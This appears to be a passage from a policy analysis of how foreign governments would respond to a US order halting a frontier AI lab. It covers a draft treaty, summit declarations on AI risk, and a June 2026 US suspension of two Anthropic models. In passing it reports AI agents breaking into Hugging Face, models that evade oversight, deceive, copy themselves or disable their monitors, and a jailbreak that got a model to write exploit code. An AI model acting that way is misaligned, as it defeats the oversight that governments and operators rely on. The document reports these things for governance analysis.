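The weak point is the assumption that the two governments act independently. Washington and Beijing might agree on a needless halt because it would keep everyone else behind them both. If the host thought that the two always acted together, the second signature would add nothing and its estimate would stay at 15 percent. Several features of the draft could make an official in New Delhi suspect this. The United States and China would be the only members of its governing council at first, and perhaps permanently. The council would settle disputes as a "neutral arbitrator" even when one of its members was involved. Only countries that joined the agreement could own or run the relevant AI chips. Results of the agreement's tests on new models would be secret by default, so governments outside the council might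 see little of the evidence. The draft also uses the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model, and India has never signed that treaty.

MIRI describes rewards for countries that join the coalition and penalties for those that refuse. Those that join would get supervised access to the coalition's computers for harmless uses, and poorer ones would get technical help and pay a smaller share of the costs. Those that refuse could lose access to chips and chip-making equipment, and face sanctions, visa restrictions and import bans on their AI services. If all else failed, the coalition could use cyber operations or targeted military force against a project that was trying to build superintelligence. The draft requires states that use force to explain their reasons in public and to stop once the project stops.

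MIRI also worries that even a few researchers who moved to a country outside the agreement could give that country's AI projects a disproportionate boost. The draft would therefore forbid citizens and companies of member states to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world, and researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. The draft also includes paid positions in safer research, which would make researchers more expensive for a host to hire.

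These terms would deter the sceptical host, which good intentions alone could not persuade. If the penalties for sheltering a team rose from 2 to 8, the host's expected cost would rise from 5.7 to 11.7 and it would refuse, even though it still thought the danger was exaggerated. But a worldwide halt would also make the team more valuable, because it would be one of the few groups still working at the frontier. If the benefit rose from 10 to 15, the host would take the team in.

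The authors admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and they call their numerical limits guesses. They suggest starting with smaller steps such as secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on is roughly such a step, but an order that Washington explained through it would still have only one government's signature.

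## What governments outside the West have said about frontier AI risk, and what their officials believe

Ministers who had only weeks to judge a foreign halt order would start from what they already believed about AI. Governments outside the West have been signing texts on AI since November 2023, when Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. BRICS, a group founded by Brazil, Russia, India and China that now includes Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, has also issued texts on AI. In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and the following week 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed.

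### What the texts contain

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They attributed part of the danger to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do something other than what people wanted. The signatories included China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda; Russia did not attend.

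Six months later, ministers from 27 countries were more specific in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised a severe risk from models that could "evade human oversight", for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying themselves without approval. The AI Kill Switch Act, which came two years later, covers some of the same behaviour. If the US government stopped a laboratory because its model had hidden what it was doing, American diplomats could remind the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Singapore or India that their own ministers had recognised this risk. They could not do so with China, Brazil or Russia, which are not on the Seoul list.

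The Seoul ministers also saw a growing role for governments in promoting outside tests of risky frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". That wording would cover the work of a team that moved to the Emirates and kept training there, so the host could hardly claim that testing the model was only Washington's responsibility.

Later texts would give a home state much less to quote.

| Text | Who signed or refused | Severe risk or loss of control | Access, development and sovereignty | Unilateral restrictions |
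|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, China, India and Brazil; not Russia | "catastrophic" harm; "issues of control" | Help for developing countries; risk categories to suit "national circumstances" | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US, India and the UAE; not China, Brazil or Russia | "severe risks" from models that evade oversight, deceive or copy themselves | Equitable sharing of benefits; help for developing countries | None |
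| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, including China, India and Brazil; the US and UK refused | General commitment to safe and trustworthy AI | Narrower digital divides; capacity-building | Worry about market concentration; nothing on export controls |
| BRICS leaders' AI statement, July 2025 | BRICS leaders | "Prudent approach" to human-level AI, mainly for fear that a few actors will own it | "Digital sovereignty"; every country's right to develop AI | Call for access to "critical components"; no mention of export controls |
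| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, China and Russia | None | Affordable access to AI resources; respect for "national sovereignty" | None |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | 29 countries at first, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | In China's summary, only the aim of "safe" development | Wider access to AI; benefit for all humanity | None in China's summary |
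| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Nobody signed; 163 countries sent delegations, and the co-chairs wrote a summary | Sessions on safe AI and human oversight | Investment in computing, data and skills | Not among the main themes |
| BRICS summit declaration, September 2026 | BRICS leaders, unanimously | "Potential risks", unspecified | A "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem" | Concern about unilateral tariffs and other trade barriers |

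### The warnings faded

Severe risk was most prominent in the first two texts and had almost disappeared by early 2026, while access and sovereignty became more prominent. The Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals ready before Paris on the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. A year later, the New Delhi Declaration did not contain the words "risk" or "safety" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Its passage on trust commends "industry-led voluntary measures". According to Fortune (2026), the text came out late on a Saturday, a day after most people expected it, and by then both Washington and Beijing had endorsed it.

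In their 2025 statement, the BRICS leaders called for prudence towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. They feared that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" would widen inequality and create new forms of technological dependence. A government that sees the danger this way has little reason to refuse a laboratory halted elsewhere, since taking it in would spread the technology to another country.

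Most exceptions to the trend lie outside the texts that governments signed. China's standards committee has written about loss of control in more concrete terms every year. The UN's scientific panel, whose 40 members come from every region, reported in Geneva that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, opened the Geneva meeting by warning that "an experiment is being run on our own societies" (United Nations in Ukraine, *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*, 2026). But the panel and Guterres do not speak for member states, and no state has to agree with them.

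The recurring themes of the co-chairs' summary were closer to the BRICS list. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) names the divide between rich and poor countries, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and children, and international cooperation.

Western governments have helped the warnings fade. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its institute a few months later. In June 2026, at a Washington summit on supply chains for chips and minerals, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement that Tanner and colleagues describe as aligned on a pro-growth approach to AI. An official in Jakarta who received an American halt order could reasonably question whether Washington was really worried about AI.

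The texts are also milder about American restrictions than Chinese newspapers are. None of the three that the United States signed criticizes them. In 2025 the BRICS leaders asked for easier access to AI technology and its critical components, presumably chips, and warned against technical standards that keep smaller companies out of markets, but they did not mention export controls. At their September 2026 summit they objected to unilateral tariff and non-tariff measures, which they said conflict with world trade rules, according to Hindustan Times' *Terror, tariffs and AI* (2026). That complaint was about trade in general, and India and the Emirates, which both want American chips, may have preferred to keep it general.

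BRICS leaders support the right of all countries "to establish their own regulatory frameworks within their jurisdictions". In a dispute over a halt order, the US government could cite that right to defend stopping a laboratory in California, and the Brazilian government could cite it to let the team continue its work after moving to Brasília.

### The Shanghai organisation

WAICO is the only entry in the table that creates a new permanent body. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that is to guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's objectives. Neither account mentions a duty to stop dangerous projects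 or to respect another member's decision to stop one.

According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Fudan University (2026) reports that seven more countries signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China presents itself as the champion of developing countries "who are being left behind in the AI race".

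The organisation could affect what happens to a halted American laboratory even without any power over its members. Beijing could use its regular meetings to explain the halt order to several dozen governments, and might well describe it as containment. If Beijing had issued the order instead, it could use the same meetings to ask those governments not to take the team in.

### What a signature reveals

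The shift shown in the table probably reflects the priorities of the summit hosts, rather than governments losing their fear of AI. Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in 2026. It is very unlikely that those 26 governments decided in the intervening 27 months that AI could no longer do catastrophic harm, while the models became far more capable. Britain organised a summit about safety, and India organised one about development. The host usually prepares the first draft of a declaration, the delegations remove whatever they cannot accept, and nearly everyone signs what is left.

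Signing a summit declaration commits a government to very little. The New Delhi Declaration is voluntary, and the Bletchley signatories promised mainly to cooperate, do research and meet again. Governments that feared AI would sign for that reason, but others would sign to please the host or to avoid a headline about their absence. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a government is afraid. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a government seriously fears loss of control, and that 95 percent of fearful governments and 90 percent of unworried ones would sign. By Bayes' rule, a signature should raise the observer's estimate to only 31 percent. These numbers are invented, but such a small change is typical for gestures that require little commitment.

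Refusing to sign a statement on AI should reveal more about a government's views than signing does, because a refusal attracts attention and annoys the host, but governments refuse for different reasons. Business Standard (2025) listed the United States and Britain as the two major countries that would not sign in Paris. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the statement gave too little attention to the harder questions of national security. A list of the countries that refused would not show that the United States feared regulation and Britain thought the text too weak.

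Translation also makes official statements harder to interpret, because the Chinese word *anquan*, the Russian *bezopasnost* and the Portuguese *segurança* can each mean either safety or security. Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a group led by China and Russia whose official languages are Chinese and Russian, agreed to "uphold a balance between development and security" in AI regulation, according to the English version in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. "Security" here might refer to machines that escape control, to foreign spies and political unrest, or to all of these. Chinese and Russian officials who use the same word in a meeting may mean different things by it.

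A signature leaves a record that colleagues can cite, which makes motivated reasoning harder. A foreign minister who wanted to call loss of control over AI an American invention would first have to explain away the Seoul statement. In a divided cabinet, that could help whoever wanted to refuse to shelter the AI team.

### India

India signed the summit statements at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, co-chaired the Paris summit, and hosted both the New Delhi summit in February and the BRICS summit in September. Its domestic policy is more explicit about danger than its summit diplomacy. In November 2025 the electronics ministry issued AI governance guidelines that favour "innovation over restraint", other things being equal. The guidelines also list loss of control over AI systems as a risk, along with disruption to the supply of AI from market concentration and geopolitical instability.

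An Indian official reading an American halt order could therefore see two of his own government's concerns in it, that AI systems may escape control and that a foreign power may cut off supply. Prime Minister Narendra Modi raised the second in September, when he warned the BRICS summit about the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals", as Dash (2026) reports in *BRICS Summit 2026*. He also said that developing countries must move from being a "rule-taker" to a "rule-shaper", according to allAfrica's *BRICS Summit Backs Stronger Global South Voice* (2026). If Washington asked India to honour an order it had no part in, it would be asking India to be a rule-taker again. New Delhi might be more receptive if Washington first invited Indian scientists to examine the evidence.

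The passages of the BRICS declaration quoted in Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access* (2026) call for "mitigating potential risks" without naming any. The leaders adopted the declaration at the summit Modi hosted, on 12 September, the same day Amodei published his essay, so it could not have been a response to him.

### Brazil

Brazil signed the Bletchley Declaration, is absent from the Seoul statement, and joined WAICO as a founder. It stated its clearest position in 2025, when it chaired BRICS and hosted the summit that produced the AI statement. According to D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said there that AI should benefit more than a small minority and should not let "millionaires" manipulate people.

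Lula is suspicious of companies as well as countries. A Brazilian government that shared his suspicion would have some sympathy for a developing country's right to AI, but it would be uncomfortable hosting a laboratory run by Californian millionaires who had just defied their own regulator. In December 2024 the Brazilian Senate passed a bill that would sort AI systems by risk and forbid a few outright, including autonomous weapons. A senator who voted for it would find the idea of a halt order familiar, whatever he thought of the government that issued one.

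### Russia

Russia took no part in the Bletchley and Seoul texts and does not appear among the Paris signatories, but it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration and helped to found WAICO. By the time Russia joined, the texts no longer dealt with severe risk. The simplest explanation is that Western governments invited Russia to few meetings after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

President Vladimir Putin has talked about AI mostly as a contest. He told Russian schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and in November 2023 he called the dominance of foreign AI models in Russia unacceptable. These were public speeches meant to impress an audience, so they are better evidence of Russian policy than of how dangerous anyone privately thinks AI is. Given that policy, Moscow would probably be quicker than New Delhi, Brasília or Abu Dhabi to call an American order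 a pretext. It would also have less to fear from new Western chip sanctions because it is already under them, but it would struggle to find enough chips for a laboratory that wanted to train frontier models.

### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates endorsed the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts and belong to BRICS. They have therefore recognised both the severe risk of models that evade oversight and every country's right to develop AI. TV BRICS lists neighbouring Oman among WAICO's founders but does not list the Emirates as a member.

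Omar Al Olama of the United Arab Emirates became the world's first minister for AI in 2017. He told audiences in 2023 that the Middle East had fallen behind Europe because its Ottoman rulers banned the printing press, and he presented this as a lesson about overregulating a new technology. If he reasons from that example, he would probably see a halt order as a similar mistake. His own scientists could point out that an AI system, unlike a printing press, might disable its monitors. He also has American suppliers to consider, and the Emirates' promise in November to help protect American technology suggests that the government takes them seriously.

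### The African Union

The African Union, which has 55 member states, signed the Paris statement, and its governments endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. The strategy treats AI chiefly as a means of development and calls for data, computing power and skills. The risks it discusses mostly come from people using ordinary systems badly or from foreign companies controlling the technology.

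Requests for shelter would go to the Union's member states, because they control their own visas and electricity. Their positions on AI vary a good deal. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed both the Bletchley and the Seoul texts, and Kenya joined an international network of government AI safety-testing institutes at its launch in November 2024. At least ten other African governments have since signed up to WAICO. Few of them have data centres that could support a laboratory training new models, so the most likely applicant would be a small team with a finished model. A ministry that had never seen a frontier system, and had no institute to test one, might believe what the founders said about its safety.

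### What officials say when someone asks them

The closest thing to a worldwide poll of governments was the consultation before the Geneva dialogue. Over six months, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, campaigners and researchers. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, and that most of the other groups put safety first.

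This result fits the trend in the declarations, and it comes from a source that no summit host drafted. But it is a ranking of what governments want the UN to work on, and a minister might fear a runaway AI yet think the UN is the wrong place to deal with it. Poorer countries also need engineers and computers before they can test anything, so some may count capacity as part of safety. The result also covers governments in general, so it can't show whether Nigeria's priorities differ from Norway's.

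Participants at a private meeting of policy specialists on 23 July thought that views of AI risk were converging across forums, partly because of the major scientific reports, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues that does not name speakers. Several thought the UN panel's report took the discussion beyond capacity and into safety and security. Others found the Geneva discussions abstract.

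Direct surveys of officials would be better evidence, and researchers have run some in the United States. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local officials there in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, about the effects they expected from AI and the regulations they supported. Many respondents did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. Between the two surveys, support for government regulation rose to a majority among Republicans.

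The views of American local officials are a poor guide to those of ministers in Riyadh or Brasília. The study is useful here mainly because it shows how quickly its respondents changed their minds, within a year or so and after the release of a single product. An answer that an Emirati or Indian official gave before the Hugging Face breach may therefore be out of date. A useful survey of possible hosts would need to ask about the danger and the messenger separately. It could ask how likely officials think it is that an AI system will escape its operators within five years, and whether they would believe an American, Chinese or British warning that one had. Letting officials answer anonymously could also reduce the posturing common in the declarations.

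### The argument inside China

More is known about officials' thinking in China than in most other possible hosts, because many foreign researchers read what its elite writes. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, traced how worries about catastrophic AI risks spread from a few scientists to the leadership. He pointed to a July 2024 decision by the Communist Party's Central Committee that called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety.

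The following month, The Economist's *Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?* reported that some scientists and officials wanted strong safeguards against catastrophe, while others thought China's greater danger was falling behind. It quoted a study guide on the July decision that advised party officials to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety".

A study guide is somewhat better evidence of what officials believe than a summit declaration, because it was written to instruct subordinates who would have to act on it, not to bargain with foreigners. But officials in China learn to repeat the line in such guides whether or not they believe it, and the word translated as "safety" is again *anquan*, which also means "security". The division that The Economist found is probably more useful evidence. A halted American laboratory that approached China would meet people from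 both camps, and its chances of finding shelter would depend on whether its letter went first to a ministry that promotes industry or to one concerned with security.

### Public opinion

Polls of the public cover far more countries, and their results are fairly consistent. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83 percent agreed, in Indonesia 80 percent and in Thailand 77 percent, compared with 39 percent in the United States and 36 percent in the Netherlands.

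These people were judging phone apps and chatbots. The poll did not ask about systems that copy themselves onto other computers, which could frighten even someone who likes a translation app. Ipsos also interviewed people online, and it cautions that its respondents in countries such as India, Indonesia and Brazil are richer, more urban and better educated than the general population. This makes the poll less representative of the public, but it may bring the sample slightly closer to the class that officials come from.

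The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively, which bears on how a host would receive an order. In the median country, 37 percent trusted the United States, 27 percent trusted China and 53 percent trusted the European Union. In India, 89 percent trusted their own government. A prime minister who said his own scientists had examined the system and rejected it would probably persuade more people than one who said Washington had asked him to reject it.

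Public opinion would matter most after an accident, or if a newspaper discovered the team. A leader who expected that might think ahead about how the decision would look.

### Better evidence of belief

The best evidence would come from choices that an unworried government would be unlikely to make. Suppose the observer who gave a 30 percent chance that a government fears loss of control learns that it has spent heavily on an institute to test frontier models. If 40 percent of fearful governments would do that, and only 5 percent of unworried ones, the estimate should rise to 77 percent. A year's budget for such an institute is therefore much stronger evidence than signing the Bletchley Declaration. Singapore and Kenya belonged to the network of testing institutes from its launch, and India announced its own institute in January 2025. An observer would still need to know how much the institutes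 spend and whether they test for loss of control or mainly for bias and fraud.

Rules that bind a government's own favoured companies are also evidence of what its officials believe. If the UAE required G42 to stop training when a model disabled its monitors, the rule would set back a company Abu Dhabi favours and show which danger officials had in mind. Refusing to buy or host a profitable system on safety grounds would also be evidence, provided that neither price nor American pressure could explain the refusal.

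Private records would be better evidence still, if they became public. The most useful would be those from July 2026, when governments had to decide whether to respond to the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A cybersecurity agency that spent the following week checking its own data centres for similar agents probably believed that such systems can get loose. A government whose agency only asked AI companies whether the news would help their sales would be a likely host, even if it had signed every text in the table.

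## How foreign governments read the US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, and the company switched them off for everyone. This is the closest any event has come to testing how other countries would receive a halt order. In public, foreign leaders said much more about their dependence on American AI than about whether the models were dangerous.

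### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same model with different safeguards. The company offered Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the public. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 on the Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says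 the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick did not explain what had prompted the order. Anthropic later said that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to phrase requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 then found several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and reported that many weaker ones found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the exploit.

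Anthropic objected on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It called the order a misunderstanding, which is the honest-mistake reading, but it also had a commercial reason to be polite because it needed the same officials to relent.

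The US restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). It had also trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests.

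It is still hard to say how good the government's case was. Asked about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Kessler credited the department's AI testing centre with assessing such risks, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic says researchers from the same centre tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Officials may have had another reason, since *Le blocage de l'accès aux modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5 d'Anthropic*, an article on the French site Developpez, mentions suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

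### The European Commission and Britain

The European Commission came closest to discussing the danger. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 13 June that the shutdown showed Europe's need for technological sovereignty and the importance of its existing laws on cybersecurity and AI. He added that Brussels was talking to its allies about addressing all the risks of the newest models (Swissinfo's *Bruselas*). A few days later, according to Euronews (2026), the Commission accepted that measures against the serious risks of powerful AI were justified but said they should not discriminate against trusted partners, and Regnier argued that no partner was more trusted than Europe.

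The Commission granted that such models can be dangerous but did not say whether Fable 5 was. Its complaint about discrimination resembles the one that four Asian countries used to win the shrimp case. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026)). Her post defended Europeans against the suggestion that they were a threat and did not address the model's abilities.

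Britain was better placed than most countries to judge the order, because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. But the British reaction that Developpez reports was about dependence. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, said in a video that Britain took other threats to its sovereignty very seriously but had not learned to take this one as seriously. His government may well have had a technical opinion that it kept for private talks with Washington.

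### France

Emmanuel Macron hosted the G7 summit in Évian a few days after the order. When a reporter asked whether the other members had pressed Trump to restore access, Macron said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. He also warned that American AI firms could lose value if they switched off access like a light, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

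These remarks were about dependence and money, but Macron's diplomacy also implied that the models could be dangerous. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that he led talks with G7 leaders and technology executives on deploying the most advanced models through trusted partners. That arrangement makes sense only if some people should not have the models. Macron seems to have accepted that access should be restricted and wanted France to be among the countries that kept access.

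Anne Le Hénanff, his minister for AI, did say in an interview on 15 June, reported in RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026), that Europe had a framework to keep AI under control. She added that the suspension would help Europe reduce its dependence. A minister that confident in European rules might also believe that France could safely supervise a laboratory that Washington had halted.

The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, focused on dependence. Its *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the order as a further step towards making it normal for countries to cut off access to foreign services, and proposes ways to give Europe more digital autonomy. Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Council saw the suspension as a warning and called for a response.

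French politicians outside the government went further, less than a year before a presidential election. Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister who leads Macron's party, called Anthropic the Americans' "Strait of Hormuz", after the shipping lane that much of the world's oil passes through. The left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon called the order a political settling of scores between the White House and Anthropic, according to Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5*. Of all these people, he most clearly expressed the view that the order's stated reason was a pretext. The conservative Bruno Retailleau told Amodei that he would be welcome in Paris.

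### Canada and India

On 14 June Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke only of dependence, saying that this kind of thing could happen "with overreliance on certain models" and that it was never a good idea to have one option (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*). He did not criticise the American government by name in those remarks. If he wanted to keep good relations with Washington, he had good reason to talk about Canada's choices instead of America's motives.

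Narendra Modi joined Macron at the G7 in asking what would happen to an economy if a foreign government could switch off the AI it depended on, according to Silicon Canals' *The Anthropic shutdown was triggered by a single Amazon safety flag*. The Indian government's guidelines list both loss of control and disrupted supply as risks, and the order led Modi to speak about supply.

Indian business people were more outspoken, and The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* explains why. India was Anthropic's second-largest market, and one day before the order Tata Consultancy Services had announced a partnership to train 50,000 employees on Claude. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of Infosys, called for a sovereign AI fund of about $5 billion a year, compared with a total budget of about $1.25 billion for India's existing programme.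 Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, wanted India to use smaller and open-source models, including Chinese ones. The policy expert Prasanto Roy said that "American AI models are bound to American geopolitics".

None of the three was reported as commenting on whether Fable 5 was safe. Pai and Vembu were arguing for policies that would help Indian technology companies, so their alarm was partly self-interested, but it was still influential in a country whose leader was making a similar complaint at the summit.

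### Products as replies

The most visible early replies from China and Japan were commercial. The day after the order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face later used to investigate the break-in it suffered. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) say in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Z.ai marketed the model by promising access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published an open model based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its own model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

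Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three announcements as responses to the order. Models take a long time to train, so the order can have affected little more than the timing and advertising. Sakana's slogan shows that a Japanese company expected fear of Washington to sell a product, but it is much weaker evidence of how Japan's ministries read the order. In China's state press, a China Daily commentary compared the order to the Cold War.

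Emirati officials could watch the dispute knowing that they already had a model Washington could not switch off, though a weaker one than Fable 5. The United Arab Emirates' K2-Think model builds on Qwen, as does Singapore's national model. The UAE did not choose Qwen in response to the order, and Qwen's price and open licence could explain the choice.

### Why the order sounded like a threat

Lutnick's choice of rule did the most damage among allies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that he cited a regulation on military intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every country. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick was worried about Chinese and Russian military intelligence, a concern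 that cannot explain a ban on Canadians. Alliancy's French commentary *Le kill switch sur Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026) takes the security argument fairly seriously because Mythos 5 can find and combine software flaws without human help. Its main objection is that the order did not distinguish allies from adversaries.

Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution saw something similar as acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files on American surveillance. Barack Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Kerry (2026) recalls in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the Obama administration later declassified a good deal of information and set up an independent review, but distrust persisted. The EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on transferring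 Europeans' data to the United States.

Foreign governments also had very little information. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. The press did not report the contents of Lutnick's letter until 15 June, after the Commission and Carney had commented. For the first three days, the most detailed public account came from Anthropic.

The order also named only one company, which Axios noted was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. This made Mélenchon's suspicion easy to believe. Later that month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after discussions with the government, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company's models. But foreign leaders had mostly formed their opinions by then.

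The order's secrecy and its distinction by nationality came largely from the legal tool. An "is informed" letter lets the Commerce Department tell one company, confidentially, that it needs a licence, and export law treats people differently by nationality. Kessler said such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, so American diplomats had no guaranteed chance to object on behalf of allies. Officials who sincerely feared a model but had no statute for stopping it might have sent the same letter. Foreign governments could therefore learn less about Lutnick's motives from the letter's form than many people assumed.

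On 2 June the White House issued an executive order that explicitly barred mandatory government licensing, but ten days later it required a licence for two models. The administration's reluctance to license AI might have made the new requirement more believable if Lutnick had published his evidence, but Kerry saw "haphazard lurches" in policy. CEPA, a Washington think tank, published a more sympathetic explanation, that American officials had realised chip controls were not holding China back enough. That would make the requirement more rational, but it would also make it an attempt to contain China.

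### The sovereign AI response

The order strengthened existing plans for technological sovereignty by giving their supporters a widely known example. The EU had launched its technology sovereignty initiative at the start of June, before Fable 5 came out. Kerry counts about 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects as of 2026, and most of that spending can hardly have begun in the three weeks between the order and his article.

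European researchers disagreed about how Europe should respond. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich, who wanted an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build models to compete with Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said Europe lacks large data centres and enough power generation. A laboratory that fled to Europe would bring expertise but would not fix the power shortage.

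Lutnick proposed to the other G7 members that "trusted partners" get privileged access to the newest models. CEPA objected that allies would then compete for a place on a list that Washington could change at any time. The power to change the list would be useful to a home state trying to enforce a halt, because a country on the list could lose its access if it sheltered a halted American laboratory. The threat would matter less to a country with its own frontier models.

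### From cutting off access to halting a project

Unlike a full halt, the June order let Anthropic keep the model's weights and its American staff go on working, so nobody had a strong reason to leave. Foreign employees had the most reason, since the order locked them out of a model they had helped to build. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories at up to 70 percent. Some of those people are US citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover, but a year-long ban might have driven many of the others abroad. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5 after two weeks, and nobody is known to have fled.

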